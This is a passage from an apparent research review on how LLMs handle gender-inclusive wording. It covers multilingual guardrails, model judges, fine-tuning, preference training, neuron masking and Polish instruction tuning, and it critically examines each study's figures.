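The raters found more gender mistakes with guardrails than without in several languages, including Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, though Sitaram and colleagues call these increases slight. Speakers of Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish had agreed with the style guide more than average (4.5, 4.5 and 4.7), so approval from native speakers evidently does not guarantee that a model will apply a rule correctly.

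One possible cause is that a guardrail against assumptions encourages neutral wording for everybody, including people whose gender the transcript states. In English, the summary would then use "they" for Anna, who uses "she". The problem is worse in Russian because summaries are mostly in the past tense, where singular verbs show gender. The obvious way to avoid this is to use the plural, which Russian speakers find very unnatural for one person. A model that avoids feminine forms but lacks a good neutral one may end up using the masculine. If the participant was a woman, raters could count either neutral or masculine wording as a mistake. This explanation is a guess, because the published averages do not separate neutral wording from the wrong gender.

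Hungarian needs a different explanation because its pronoun "ő" means both "he" and "she" and its verbs do not show gender. A Hungarian summary can contain a gender mistake only if it uses a gendered noun or title, or explicitly describes someone as a man or a woman. A summary of a business meeting would normally have little reason to do so, but there was a reason in this test.

### Why 70% is not the rate of spontaneous assumptions

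In the summary prompt, printed in their appendix, Sitaram and colleagues instruct the model to name the participants and specify each one's gender. A model that follows this instruction must either assign a gender to the person whose gender cannot be identified or write that it is unknown. Many of the gender assumptions in the baseline may just result from the model following this instruction.

Ordinary users who ask for a summary don't also ask for a list of genders. The 70% therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-4o would assume someone's gender in everyday summaries, and the fall to 24% doesn't measure how much the guardrail would help those users. Some of the fall may come from the guardrail cancelling the request for genders. If so, deleting that request might have achieved part of the improvement without a guardrail.

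The result still shows that when one part of a prompt asked for genders and another warned against guessing them, the warning usually prevailed. This matters to companies, whose prompts are often added to over time and contain conflicting requests. But it is a different finding from the one the headline figures suggest.

The baseline also depends on how many transcripts made an error possible. The model can assume a gender only when at least one participant's gender is unstated, and the researchers requested such a participant in only some of the scenarios. If 16 of the 20 meetings had one, a rate of 70% over all 20 would mean that the model assumed a gender in 14 of those 16, or 88%. A more useful figure would be the share of people with unstated gender to whom the summary assigned a gender.

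Kotek and colleagues' rewriting prompts did not mention gender, and misgendering stayed under 5% when the original text contained "he" or "she", far below the 26% of summaries with a mistake. Much of that gap could come from the unit of counting. If a meeting has three participants and the model misgenders each one 5% of the time, about 14% of summaries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.95³). Meetings are also harder because a model can mix up the participants. Kotek and colleagues noticed such confusion when a text mentioned several people. They mostly kept their own texts to one main person because their writers also found texts with several people confusing.

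### Pronouns that the model never receives

Every mistake in the study involved a person whose gender was given in the transcript. In real meetings, this information is often stored elsewhere. In *Pronouns still incorrect*, a post on Zoom's forum, the customer CharlieW (2025) complained that Zoom's AI Companion called her "he" in every meeting summary, although she had saved "she/her/hers" in her profile months earlier. An employee replied in December 2025 that the software did not automatically apply saved pronouns to summaries, and suggested adding them to her display name. This presumably works because the name appears in the text that the model reads.

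Better guardrails alone would not have helped this customer much. An instruction to respect people's pronouns doesn't help if the model never sees the "she", and an instruction not to guess would at best have produced a neutral summary. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant can use the pronouns on a person's profile when it writes meeting recaps, and if the profile has none, it uses the name or a neutral pronoun such as "they". This is the same policy as "known pronouns, otherwise 'they'" in the hospital example. It suits English, but in other languages the fallback runs into the problems that the Russian and Croatian speakers described, and repeating the name doesn't make a gendered verb neutral.

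### Comparisons the study did not make

The study compared a guardrail only with no guardrail, not with a single instruction for all languages, such as "Do not assume anyone's gender, and use the gender that the transcript states". It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from adapting the rules to each language. GPT-4o might have avoided most assumptions after one general sentence, particularly since many of them seem to have resulted from the prompt.

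The native speakers' contribution is uncertain for a similar reason. The team did not test the original style guide against the revised guardrails, so it is unclear whether the survey improved the summaries or only made the rules more acceptable. Acceptability is valuable in itself. If German users dislike the star, a guardrail that avoids it is better for them even if the summaries contain just as many assumptions. But the error rates and quality score might not capture that benefit, and the team did not ask the raters which version they would prefer to receive.

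An inexpensive follow-up could use the same transcripts to compare the ordinary prompt with three others: a prompt without the request for genders, a prompt with a universal instruction, and a prompt with the local guardrail. The team has released its guardrails and transcripts, so other researchers could run this comparison on current models. They would need to include languages of different types, because a universal instruction is most likely to work in English and Turkish and to fail in Russian or Hebrew.

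In the preprint, GPT-4o wrote the transcripts, checked them, summarised them and judged the summaries. Its own text may be unusually easy for it to summarise, although the corrections by native speakers reduce this problem. GPT-4o is also old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer model might make fewer assumptions about gender or follow the guardrails more reliably. Sitaram and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one application and few transcripts per language, and that they left out large language families such as Bantu, whose languages can have as many as 18 noun classes. They also warn that guardrails can increase misgendering in some uses, and recommend testing each one in the application where it will run. For multilingual products, they advise against putting all the guardrails into a single prompt.

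### How well GPT-4o agreed with the human raters

Testing each guardrail in each application would be much cheaper if a model could do the rating. Sitaram and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same task as the human raters, with a separate prompt for each of the three measures, and compared its scores with the human majority vote.

They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

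κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters most when errors are rare. If only a few summaries contain an error, a judge that never reports one will agree with the humans most of the time, even though it is useless for finding errors.

Kappa was 0.42 for assumptions, 0.14 for mistakes and 0.03 for quality. The table puts the first two in more familiar terms, using an example in which the judge and the humans each flag half of the summaries for assumptions and a fifth for mistakes. These shares are invented but close to the averages in the study.

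| | Assumptions | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged by the humans, and by the judge | 50% | 20% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa in the study | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Observed agreement that this implies | 71% | 72% |
| Errors found by the humans that the judge also flags | 71% | 31% |
| The same, if the judge flagged summaries at random | 50% | 20% |

The judge would miss more than two thirds of the summaries with a gender mistake, and would do only a little better than picking summaries at random. The agreement rate alone would not show this difference between the two tasks, because the judge would agree with the humans on about 70% of summaries in both.

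The human raters agreed with each other much more, with an average weighted kappa of 0.75, so vagueness in the task does not fully explain the judge's low scores. The judge's kappa on quality is harder to interpret. Nearly all summaries got close to full marks, which makes chance agreement high, and kappa can then be low even when the judge's average is about right. Even so, the human raters reached 0.63 on quality, which suggests that they noticed differences between summaries that GPT-4o did not.

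### Consequences for cheap testing

For Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, the human raters found more mistakes with the guardrails than without them, while the GPT-4o judge flagged fewer. A team that relied on GPT-4o would have missed the most important problem and released the Russian guardrail as an improvement.

GPT-4o's errors also varied by language and condition, so a company could not correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. In languages with little available text, it reported too few assumptions in the ordinary summaries and too many in those with guardrails, which made the guardrails look less effective than they were. It was especially inaccurate in Welsh, where it tended to report too many errors. But the amount of available text did not consistently explain the disagreement, and the choice of measure mattered more.

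The judge was also unreliable when asked to compare two summaries side by side. GPT-4o consistently rated the version with guardrails better on both kinds of gender error in every language, including those where the humans had counted more mistakes in that version. For quality, its choice depended on the order in which the two summaries appeared. Researchers can run each comparison in both orders and discard the cases where the verdict changes, but this does not catch cases where the judge is wrong in both orders.

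Other research gives similar reasons for caution. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had models judge the same correct answers in different languages. A good judge would have accepted them all, but the verdicts varied with the language, with an average kappa of about 0.3 across 25 languages. So when a judge reports more errors in Hebrew than in English, some of the difference may come from the judge.

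*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used language models as judges in multilingual research. The Microsoft study is one of 23 that compared a judge with human ratings or reference answers in at least one language. Eight papers made no such comparison, and three of those judged text in low-resource languages, where errors are most likely. The review lists three judges for the Microsoft study, GPT-4o, Phi-3.5-MoE and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but reports agreement with humans only for GPT-4o. It recommends that researchers check a judge against native speakers on a sample in every language where they use it.

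Model judges can do better on other questions about gender. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), two models judged 100 stories on three points, including the characters' status and who the main character was. They matched the majority view of four human annotators 69% to 86% of the time. Those questions concern the story as a whole, but a judge looking for a gender mistake must track several people through a transcript and a summary and notice one wrong word ending.

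Human ratings are affordable for a test of this size. If three raters each read two summaries of each of 20 transcripts, they do 120 readings per language. At ten minutes per reading, that is 20 hours of work, or $440 at $22 an hour, the lowest rate in the study, plus the agency's fees. The expense becomes a problem if a company wants to repeat the test after every change to the prompt or the model. It could then use the judge to screen for assumptions, since the judge would probably detect a large change. Native speakers could check for mistakes before each release, starting with languages like Russian, where the raters counted more mistakes with the guardrail than without it.

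## Training on rewritten text, training on preferences and editing neurons

Fine-tuning removes the need to put an instruction in every prompt, but it can make the model repeat mistakes in the training text. If that text uses "they" for everyone, the model will tend to use "they" for Anna as well.

### Half a million tokens of rewritten text

The simplest approach is to take ordinary text, replace the gendered words and train the model on the result. In *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) tried this in English on three small models.

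To list the words to replace, they first searched 200 million tokens of web text for nouns with a gendered beginning or ending, such as "spokesman" and "showgirl", and removed false matches such as "German" and "ramen". "Spokesman" occurred 44,004 times and "spokeswoman" 14,044 times, while "businessman" occurred 3,830 times and "businesswoman" 231 times.

The researchers gave each noun one neutral replacement. Swapping "-man" for "-person" works for "chairman" but not for "fireman", so they chose many replacements individually: "crewman" became "crew member", "huntsman" became "hunter" and "hitman" became "assassin". Including plurals, the list has 692 pairs, compared with 91 in an earlier rewriting program, the NeuTral Rewriter.

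The researchers applied both lists to news articles, web pages and Wikipedia, and kept only the lines in which a word had changed. This left 514,000 tokens, about as much text as four or five novels. They made two versions of this corpus, one with only the nouns replaced and one in which the NeuTral Rewriter also changed "he" and "she" to "they".

They then trained two models from 2019, GPT-2 and RoBERTa-large, and one from 2023, Phi-1.5, for one or three epochs (complete passes through the text). RoBERTa fills gaps in sentences and does not normally write text. All the training took only 30 hours on one graphics processor.

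### Mixed results on three bias tests

Bartl and Leavy used three existing tests. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, and the ideal is 50. RedditBias also compares pairs, such as "his mom is seriously devoted to cleaning" and the same sentence about "his dad". A negative score means that the model favours the stereotype. HONEST has the model complete sentences such as "The sister should work as a ..." and counts completions with hurtful words.

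The table compares each model before training with the same model after three epochs on the version with both nouns and pronouns replaced.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | RedditBias, gender (negative is stereotyped) | HONEST, women and men (hurtful completions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.87 → 54.20 | −1.28 → −1.54 | 14.0% → 12.4% |
| Phi-1.5 | 55.73 → 51.91 | −1.83 → −2.71 | 7.9% → 9.3% |
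| RoBERTa | 60.15 → 49.04 | −0.50 → 0.22 | 3.5% → 2.8% |

RoBERTa improved on all three tests, and its CrowS-Pairs score fell by a large amount, equal to about 29 of roughly 260 sentence pairs. GPT-2's score fell by only seven pairs, which could easily be chance. Phi-1.5 improved on CrowS-Pairs but became more stereotyped on RedditBias in every version of the training. Its score on the RedditBias pairs about queer people went from −0.34 to −2.16. The best number of epochs and the best version of the corpus also differed between models, so developers can't simply copy a setup from these results.

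A model that chose at random would score 50 on CrowS-Pairs, so a score of 50 doesn't prove that a model is fair. Bartl and Leavy did not test whether the models had become worse at English in general. They note that their replacements ignored context and may have produced ungrammatical or nonsensical sentences.

More importantly for inclusive wording, none of these tests measures how often a model writes gender-neutral words such as "firefighter" or "they". A model could score well on all three and still use "chairman" for anyone who chairs a meeting.

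### How "he" became "they"

Bartl and Leavy illustrate their method with a news sentence that begins "He told newsmen at the scene". The first step replaces "newsmen" with "reporters", which is an improvement because nothing suggests that the reporters were all men. The second step replaces "He" with "They", which removes the speaker's stated gender and may make a reader think that several people spoke.

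This is over-neutralisation, and here it occurs in the training data itself. News made up nearly half of the corpus, and news reports name many people whose pronouns are known. A model trained on such text may learn to predict "they" after any mention of a person, including a woman whose pronoun is "she".

Bartl and colleagues found this effect in 2025 when they tested the GPT-2 model that had trained for three epochs. After openings such as "The sportswoman was waiting on the steps. It was obvious that ...", the model was much more likely to use "they" than "he" or "she", even though the noun was gendered.

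In the original GPT-2, the match between noun and pronoun accounted for about 1.6 times as much of the variation in probability as the choice of pronoun alone. After fine-tuning, the pronoun alone accounted for about 3.2 times as much as the match. The model had learned a general preference for "they" that mostly outweighed the information in the sentence.

Models without this training, by contrast, use singular "they" too rarely. After a neutral noun such as "the athlete", Qwen-2.5 was only about an eighth as likely to use "they" as "he". Some training on singular "they" would therefore help, but Bartl and colleagues suggest replacing fewer pronouns than in the 2024 corpus. A sensible rule would be to change "he" only where the text gives no other evidence of the person's gender. This requires working out whom each pronoun refers to, which is much harder than applying a word list.

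### Masculine readings of neutral nouns

Fine-tuning did not have the intended effect on nouns either. After a neutral plural such as "the athletes", the fine-tuned GPT-2 assigned "men" a higher probability than "people" or "women". Qwen-2.5, which had no such training, assigned "people" the highest probability of the three.

One possible reason is that most of the replaced nouns were masculine. If "spokesperson" replaces "spokesman" in an article about a man, the rest of the article is still about a man, and the model may learn to associate the new word with men too. The researchers did not test this explanation. If it is right, training on a corpus in which neutral nouns occur equally often near women and men should give better results.

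German may be harder still. Bartl and colleagues tested LeoLM Mistral 7B, a German model without inclusive fine-tuning, on ten nouns in eight forms, including pairs and the gender star. "Männer" (men) was a more likely continuation than "Frauen" (women) or a neutral word for people after all eight forms, even after "Tierärztinnen" (female vets). "Frauen" and the neutral word were more probable after the inclusive forms than after the masculine form, but still less probable than "Männer".

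When the German model generated text freely, it mostly kept the gender or form used in the preceding text. It often repeated the noun, and it produced paired forms only when the text already contained them. One of the researchers labelled all 160 completions in this pilot. The results suggest that a model can continue a text inclusively by copying, without representing the people in it as gender-neutral.

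Bartl's doctoral thesis *Gender-Inclusive Language in Bias Measurement and Mitigation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes training on gender-neutral text as a promising way to reduce stereotyping. The RoBERTa results support this, but the fine-tuned GPT-2 results are more a reason for caution if the goal is a model that writes correctly about particular people.

### A test that scores the rewriting itself

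Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026), in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, report one of the few direct scores for inclusive wording after fine-tuning. They used LoRA to train a model for a competition in which teams rewrote gendered English sentences. The organisers used an LLM judge, with spot checks by experts, to score whether each system removed gender assumptions, used neutral wording and kept the meaning and fluency of the original.

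The model scored 80% on each measure and came third of nine. But Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan give no score for the same model without the training, so the effect of the training is unknown. The competition also tested only rewriting on request, so its results are weak evidence of how a model writes when nobody mentions gender. Wróblewska and Żuk did compare trained and untrained models in Polish, as the next section describes.

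### Training on pairs of answers

Training on rewritten text gives a model examples to imitate, and preference training adds examples to avoid. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

In one example from *BiasDPO* (Allam, 2024), the prompt has a gap for "he" or "she" in a sentence about a nurse who gave a patient medication. The chosen answer is that the pronoun cannot be determined, and the rejected answer is "she", on the grounds that nurses are usually women.

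Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(chosen) ÷ π_ref(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) ÷ π_ref(rejected) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how far the model may move from the original.

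At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, the expression in square brackets is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of "cannot be determined" and halves the probability of "she". The expression in brackets becomes log 2 + log 2, or 1.386. With β at 0.1, the loss falls only to 0.626. With β at 1, it would fall to 0.223. When β is high, small changes are therefore enough to make the loss low, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

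The loss depends only on the difference between the two ratios, so it can fall even if both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further. A developer who trains a model away from "she" therefore still has to check what it writes instead.

The nurse example also teaches a model to decline a question, which doesn't help when it writes a job advertisement. For an advertisement, the chosen answer might be "They will report to the ward manager" and the rejected one "She will report to the ward manager". For a text about Anna, the developer could swap the chosen and rejected answers. Pairs can teach the exception that the 2024 corpus lacked, but someone has to write enough pairs of both kinds.

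### What preference training achieved

Allam trained Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights, on about 1,100 prompts concerning gender, race and religion. On the gender questions in BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, accuracy rose from 60% to 68%. Allam's claim that the trained model beat the original on all the benchmarks holds only for the overall scores. On BOLD, which measures toxicity in free text, the score for religion worsened from 0.047 to 0.061 and the score for race from 0.014 to 0.016, although the training data covered both.

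In *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a model to rewrite gender-biased Chinese sentences. Human editors wrote the chosen answers. GPT-4 generated three kinds of rejected answer: some kept the bias, some removed it but distorted the meaning, and some kept the bias and also distorted the meaning. The second kind is especially useful because training against it discourages the model from removing bias by changing what the sentence means.

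The researchers used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1, to measure how much each rewrite overlapped with the human version. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.218 without training, 0.248 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.286 after DPO. When they trained the same model on Allam's data instead, it scored only 0.223, which is a fairly strong sign that the training pairs have to fit the task.

BLEU is a crude measure here because good rewrites of the same sentence often use different words. The ranking of the methods is probably more informative than the scores.

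General preference training to make chatbots helpful and harmless does not reliably reduce bias against transgender and nonbinary people. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) tested 16 versions of older Llama and Pythia models on openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and". They measured how much more often a model wrote negative continuations about transgender and nonbinary people than about women and men. For Llama 13B, this gap was 3.9 percentage points before any further training, 12.3 after fine-tuning on instructions and 13.1 after fine-tuning followed by preference training with DPO. When the researchers applied DPO without fine-tuning first, the gap shrank clearly in both Pythia models, barely changed in Llama 7B and grew in Llama 13B.

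Some of these negative continuations describe hardship that a sympathetic writer might also include, such as a person's fear of being fired. But a model that repeatedly follows a neutral introduction with a tragic story is treating these people differently, even if it uses "they" in every sentence.

### Effects on other biases

Training against one bias can make another worse, an effect researchers call bias spillover. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) tested for it in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all released in 2023 or 2024.

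They used BBQ for both training and testing. In one of its questions, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to identify the bad teacher. In the ambiguous version, the text gives no evidence, so the right answer is "Not answerable". In the clear version, the female teacher has many negative reviews, so she is the right answer.

The researchers turned 3,847 gender questions into 7,694 preference pairs. The ambiguous preschool question became two pairs, with "Not answerable" preferred over "The female teacher" in one and over "The male teacher" in the other. They then tested the models on held-out gender questions and on questions about age, disability, race and other characteristics.

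Over all questions, accuracy rose for every characteristic in all three models. For the ambiguous questions, the table shows a different result for physical appearance. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this and concluded that training on gender had reduced every other bias as well.

| Model | Gender, ambiguous | Physical appearance, ambiguous | Physical appearance, clear |
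|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.6% → 99.4% | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% → 89.4% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.4% → 100% | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

After the training, the models were more willing to name a person in questions about appearance. This made them more accurate when the text contained evidence for an answer, but less accurate when it did not. Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions also fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 points for disability. It rose by 11.6 points for race, so the training did not simply make the model name a person in every question.

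The size of the spillover is less certain than it looks in the table. Mistral's percentages leave out answers in the wrong format, which were more common before training. If those counted as errors, its score on physical appearance would fall by about 7.6 points instead of 11. Qwen's fall was 19 of 788 questions, and the published table for that model includes a p-value of 1.611, which is impossible.

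Accuracy also doesn't show whether the wrong answers were stereotyped, because naming either teacher without evidence counts as a mistake and only one of those answers follows the stereotype. The study did not include a model trained on unrelated pairs, so some of the change may come from practice with the BBQ format.

Answering multiple-choice questions about bad teachers is very different from writing "they" in a letter. It would still be wise to test a model on other characteristics after training it on gendered wording, and to examine ambiguous cases separately, because the problem didn't show in the average for any of the three models.

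### Adding a direction to the model's activity

Some methods change a model's internal activity while it generates text, without changing its weights. In activation steering, researchers record the activity for biased sentences and for their inclusive versions, calculate the typical difference and add it to the model's activity during generation.

Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan used this method with Gemma 3 4B in the second part of the competition, which asked for replies to sexist statements. All 47 outputs they examined began with "People of all gender identities". In response to "Boys are careless", the model wrote that people of all gender identities "lack awareness and responsibility", which made the wording inclusive but applied the insult to everyone. With stronger steering, the model sometimes ran words together. The team came sixth of seven in this part.

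### Switching off neurons

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (May 2026) describes a more selective method. The researchers ran thousands of feminine, masculine and neutral English sentences through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and recorded how active each neuron was. They assigned a neuron to a gender if it was clearly more active for that gender than for the other two. In Qwen, most of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

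They switched off the feminine and masculine neurons to produce a neutral sentence, and the masculine and neutral neurons to produce a feminine one. In every case they also gave the model a prompt that named the target gender and asked for a rewrite with the same meaning, so the comparison is between the prompt alone and the same prompt with neurons switched off.

Two raters, who did not know which method had produced each sentence, judged about 200 rewrites from each. The table gives both raters' figures.

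| | Prompt alone | Prompt and masking |
|---|---|---|
| Target gender realised | 85.4% and 86.9% | 99.0% and 94.4% |
| Meaning preserved | 98.0% and 93.4% | 100% and 85.9% |

Both raters found that masking helped the model reach the target gender. The first rater saw no loss of meaning, but the second found that the meaning had changed in about 14% of the masked rewrites, twice as many as with the prompt alone.

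The researchers also counted gendered and neutral words, and found only small changes. For feminine targets on the larger of their two datasets, the share of feminine words rose from 7.98% to 8.15% in Qwen and from 7.55% to 8.44% in Llama. This is compatible with the ratings, because if ten more rewrites in every hundred gain one correct word, and each rewrite has 15 words, the share rises by only about 0.7 points.

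Masking was least reliable for neutral targets. The share of neutral words rose in only one of the four combinations of model and dataset, from 14.19% to 14.42% in Qwen. The average number of neutral words per answer stayed at 2.08 there, so the share rose only because the answers became slightly shorter. In Llama on the same dataset, the share fell from 22.44% to 22.13%. The human ratings combine all three targets, so they don't show whether masking improved neutral rewrites.

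The published examples also give little support for masking. When the model was asked for a neutral version of a sentence about a fireman who carries a child to safety, it wrote "The firefighter rescued the child and carried them to safety" with the prompt alone. With masking it wrote "The firefighter rescued the child escape and ensured their safety", which is ungrammatical. In another example, masking changed "The chair announced the decision" to "The chairperson announced their decision". The researchers prefer the second version because it keeps a pronoun, but both are neutral.

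The prompt was also a weak baseline. It contained no worked examples, and its instructions for feminine and masculine targets were to avoid gendered terms unless necessary while preferring nouns and pronouns of the target gender. Worked examples and a clearer request might have closed much of the gap without editing any neurons. They would also work with models such as GPT or Claude, whose neurons outside developers cannot switch off.

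## Instruction tuning compared with prompting in Polish

Most studies of inclusive wording test either an instruction or further training. In 2025, Wróblewska and Żuk tested both on the same Polish texts with the same seven open models. Tuning worked much better than prompting for rewriting existing Polish, but their best model translated English into Polish better with a prompt.

### Naming women and men

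Wróblewska and Żuk want a text about patients to mention "pacjenci i pacjentki" (male and female patients). They argue only briefly that fully neutral Polish, such as the stiff "osoba ucząca" for a teacher, would be largely unnatural. They mainly object that masculine forms displace feminine ones, and naming women remedies this more directly than avoiding gender does. A Polish translator takes a similar view in *Why words matter*, published by CIOL, a British professional body for linguists. The translator says English replaces "actress" with "actor", while Polish needs the opposite approach.

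Paired feminine and masculine forms leave out people who are neither women nor men. Wróblewska and Żuk define inclusive language as marking all genders, but in practice their forms mark only two. Some nonbinary speakers of Polish try to avoid expressing gender instead. *Formy męsko- i żeńskoosobowe a niebinarni użytkownicy polszczyzny. U źródeł* (2024) describes non-standard grammatical forms proposed for this purpose, alongside examples from a magazine for gender non-normative people. "Unnatural" is a fair description of how neutral Polish sounds to most speakers, but some speakers still want to use it.

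### 23,532 examples made by hand

The training data are called the Inclusive Polish Instruction Set (IPIS). The proofreading part has 23,532 training examples and 5,278 test examples, and the translation part has 1,728 for training and 456 for testing. Linguists did the rewriting themselves because text from a larger model could have passed on that model's biases.

The sources include the EU treaties, the Polish constitution, parliamentary debates, a balanced corpus of written Polish and the internal regulations of the institute where Wróblewska and Żuk work. According to *IPIS*, the dataset's description page on Hugging Face, two annotators rewrote each passage with non-inclusive wording, and a third person checked the results. If both versions were acceptable, the team kept both. They left already neutral passages unchanged, which should teach a model when not to edit a text.

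One example is a news item about a piano competition whose jury included "8 Polaków, pianistów i pedagogów" (eight Poles, pianists and teachers). In the rewrite, this becomes "8 Pol\*aków/ek, pianist\*ów/ek i pedago\*gów/żek". The same passage names two jurors, Emanuel Ax and Bella Davidovich, and the annotators kept the masculine noun for him and the feminine noun for her. The English corpus lacked this distinction because a program turned every "he" into "they".

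Wróblewska and Żuk wrote 260 versions of the proofreading request, such as "Transform the text to its inclusive version", so that a model would not depend on one phrasing.

### The system prompt

The system prompt sets out four steps for the model to follow:

1. Identify the type of text and the forms allowed in it.
2. Find the exclusionary expressions.
3. Replace them with permitted forms.
4. Make the rest of the sentence agree.

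"Exclusionary" covers masculine generics and masculine job titles for women, such as "dyrektor Kwiatkowska" for a female director. The permitted forms depend on the type of text:

| Form | Example | Where the prompt allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Pair with "i" (and) | "pacjenci i pacjentki" (patients) | Speeches, direct address in documents, narrative texts, articles |
| Pair with a slash | "student/studentka" | All of the types listed here except direct address |
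| Inclusive asterisk | "pracowni\*ków/czek" (of employees) | Forms, documents, laws, narrative texts, articles |
| "Osoba" (person) and a description | "osoby uczestniczące w spotkaniu" (persons taking part in the meeting) | Forms, documents, laws |
| Collective noun | "personel medyczny" (medical staff) | Forms, documents, laws |

Wróblewska, Lewandowska and colleagues worked out these strategies in an earlier article, *Koncepcja form równościowych z asteryskiem inkluzywnym*. The asterisk goes between the part of the word that both forms share and the two endings. The last two rows show that the prompt accepts neutral wording in official texts, so it is less strict than one would expect from the case against neutral Polish.

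The prompt also prohibits paraphrasing and any additions that inclusive wording does not require. The untrained models had great trouble with this rule.

### Results for Bielik-11B

The best model was Bielik-11B v2.3, a Polish model with 11 billion weights. Wróblewska and Żuk tested it as released, with solved examples in the prompt, and after three epochs of LoRA training. They ran each condition with a Polish system prompt and with an English one. The tuned versions received the system prompt in both training and testing. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for proofreading.

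| Bielik-11B | No system prompt | Polish system prompt | English system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.42 | 2.51 | 2.86 |
| Untuned, with examples | 1.76 | 2.42 | 2.28 |
| Tuned | 59.85 | 36.99 | 51.94 |

The other six models followed the same pattern. The lowest score for any tuned model was 31.44, and the highest for any untuned model was 3.64. Earlier training on Polish text made little difference until the models were also instruction-tuned. PLLuM-12B, which is derived from the multilingual Mistral-Nemo, scored 1.31 untuned and 58.62 tuned, compared with 0.35 and 52.66 for Mistral-Nemo.

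### Precision, recall and F1

Before scoring, a program expands every form written with an asterisk or slash into the full masculine and feminine words and removes conjunctions and punctuation. It then compares the words with those in the linguists' version, regardless of order. For example, "This year's Oscar winners posed on the red carpet" has at least eight acceptable inclusive versions in Polish, which the program reduces to the same ten words.

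Three of those ten are missing from the ordinary masculine sentence: "tegoroczne" (this year's), "laureatki" (winners) and "pozowały" (posed), all feminine. Suppose a model adds the first two and forgets the verb. Precision is the share of its changes that are right, here 2 of 2, or 100%. Recall is the share of the required changes that it made, here 2 of 3, or 67%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

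This gives 80% for the Oscar sentence. The whole sentence is correct in ordinary Polish, where the masculine verb is standard for a mixed group, but the IPIS rules require both verbs.

The tuned Bielik-11B had a precision of 63.93 and a recall of 56.26, so its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, was 59.85. About 36% of its changes were wrong, and it missed about 44% of the changes it should have made. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, so a model can't score well by changing everything or by changing only the most obvious word.

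The same model had an accuracy of 97.37%. Accuracy is the share of all words that are right, including the many that did not need changing. Wróblewska and Żuk do not state how many words needed changing, but the three scores together imply about 3.5%. A program that changed nothing would therefore have an accuracy of about 96.5%, less than one percentage point below the best model in the study.

The next table converts the published precision and recall into numbers of words, for a text of 10,000 words in which 350 need changing.

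| Bielik-11B | Correct changes | Missed changes | Unwanted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text returned untouched | 0 | 350 | 0 |
| Untuned, English system prompt | 48 | 302 | about 2,930 |
| Tuned | 197 | 153 | 111 |
| Tuned, English system prompt | 181 | 169 | 165 |
| Tuned, Polish system prompt | 176 | 174 | 426 |

These are estimates. They reproduce the published accuracy of the tuned versions closely and that of the untuned version only roughly.

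The untuned model's main fault was changing far too much. The system prompt raised recall from 0.59 to 13.62, but the model made about 61 other changes for every correct one. Some of these were probably paraphrases. Others may have been introductions or explanations of the edits, which chat models often add, and Wróblewska and Żuk do not describe removing such remarks before scoring. Tuning beats the English system prompt by a factor of 21 on F1, but by only about four on recall, which does not penalize unwanted words.

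The system prompt made tuned models worse in all 14 combinations of model and prompt language. F1 usually fell by 3 to 12 points, but Bielik-11B lost 23 with the Polish prompt. Nearly all of that loss came from unwanted changes. Wróblewska and Żuk call the difference between the two prompt languages negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the 15-point gap in their best model. They do not explain why the prompt hurts performance. One possible cause is that training also rewarded the models for predicting the prompt itself, a long, unchanging text that took up much of each example.

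### How far the result supports tuning

The scoring favours a model that has learned the linguists' preferences, and a tuned model has seen thousands of examples of them. A rewrite that used "osoby nagrodzone" (persons who received awards) in place of the noun for the winners would lose points, even where the system prompt permits it. For a female employee, the system prompt uses "pracowniczka", while one of the printed translation examples uses "pracownica". Both are good Polish, but they are still different words after the program expands them, so a model that copied the prompt could be marked wrong.

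The tuned models were also trained on text similar to the test passages, because both came from the same collection of sources. Legal and institutional documents also repeat the same nouns many times. Nobody tested the tuned models on other kinds of text, such as job advertisements or emails, where they could score lower.

A bigger doubt is whether the test supports Wróblewska and Żuk's claim that their approach makes inclusivity an inherent feature of the models, since every proofreading request asked for inclusive wording. If the feature were inherent, a model would also use inclusive wording when a user asks for a letter to tenants and doesn't mention gender. A model could score 59.85 on this test and still write "lokatorzy" (tenants, masculine) in that letter.

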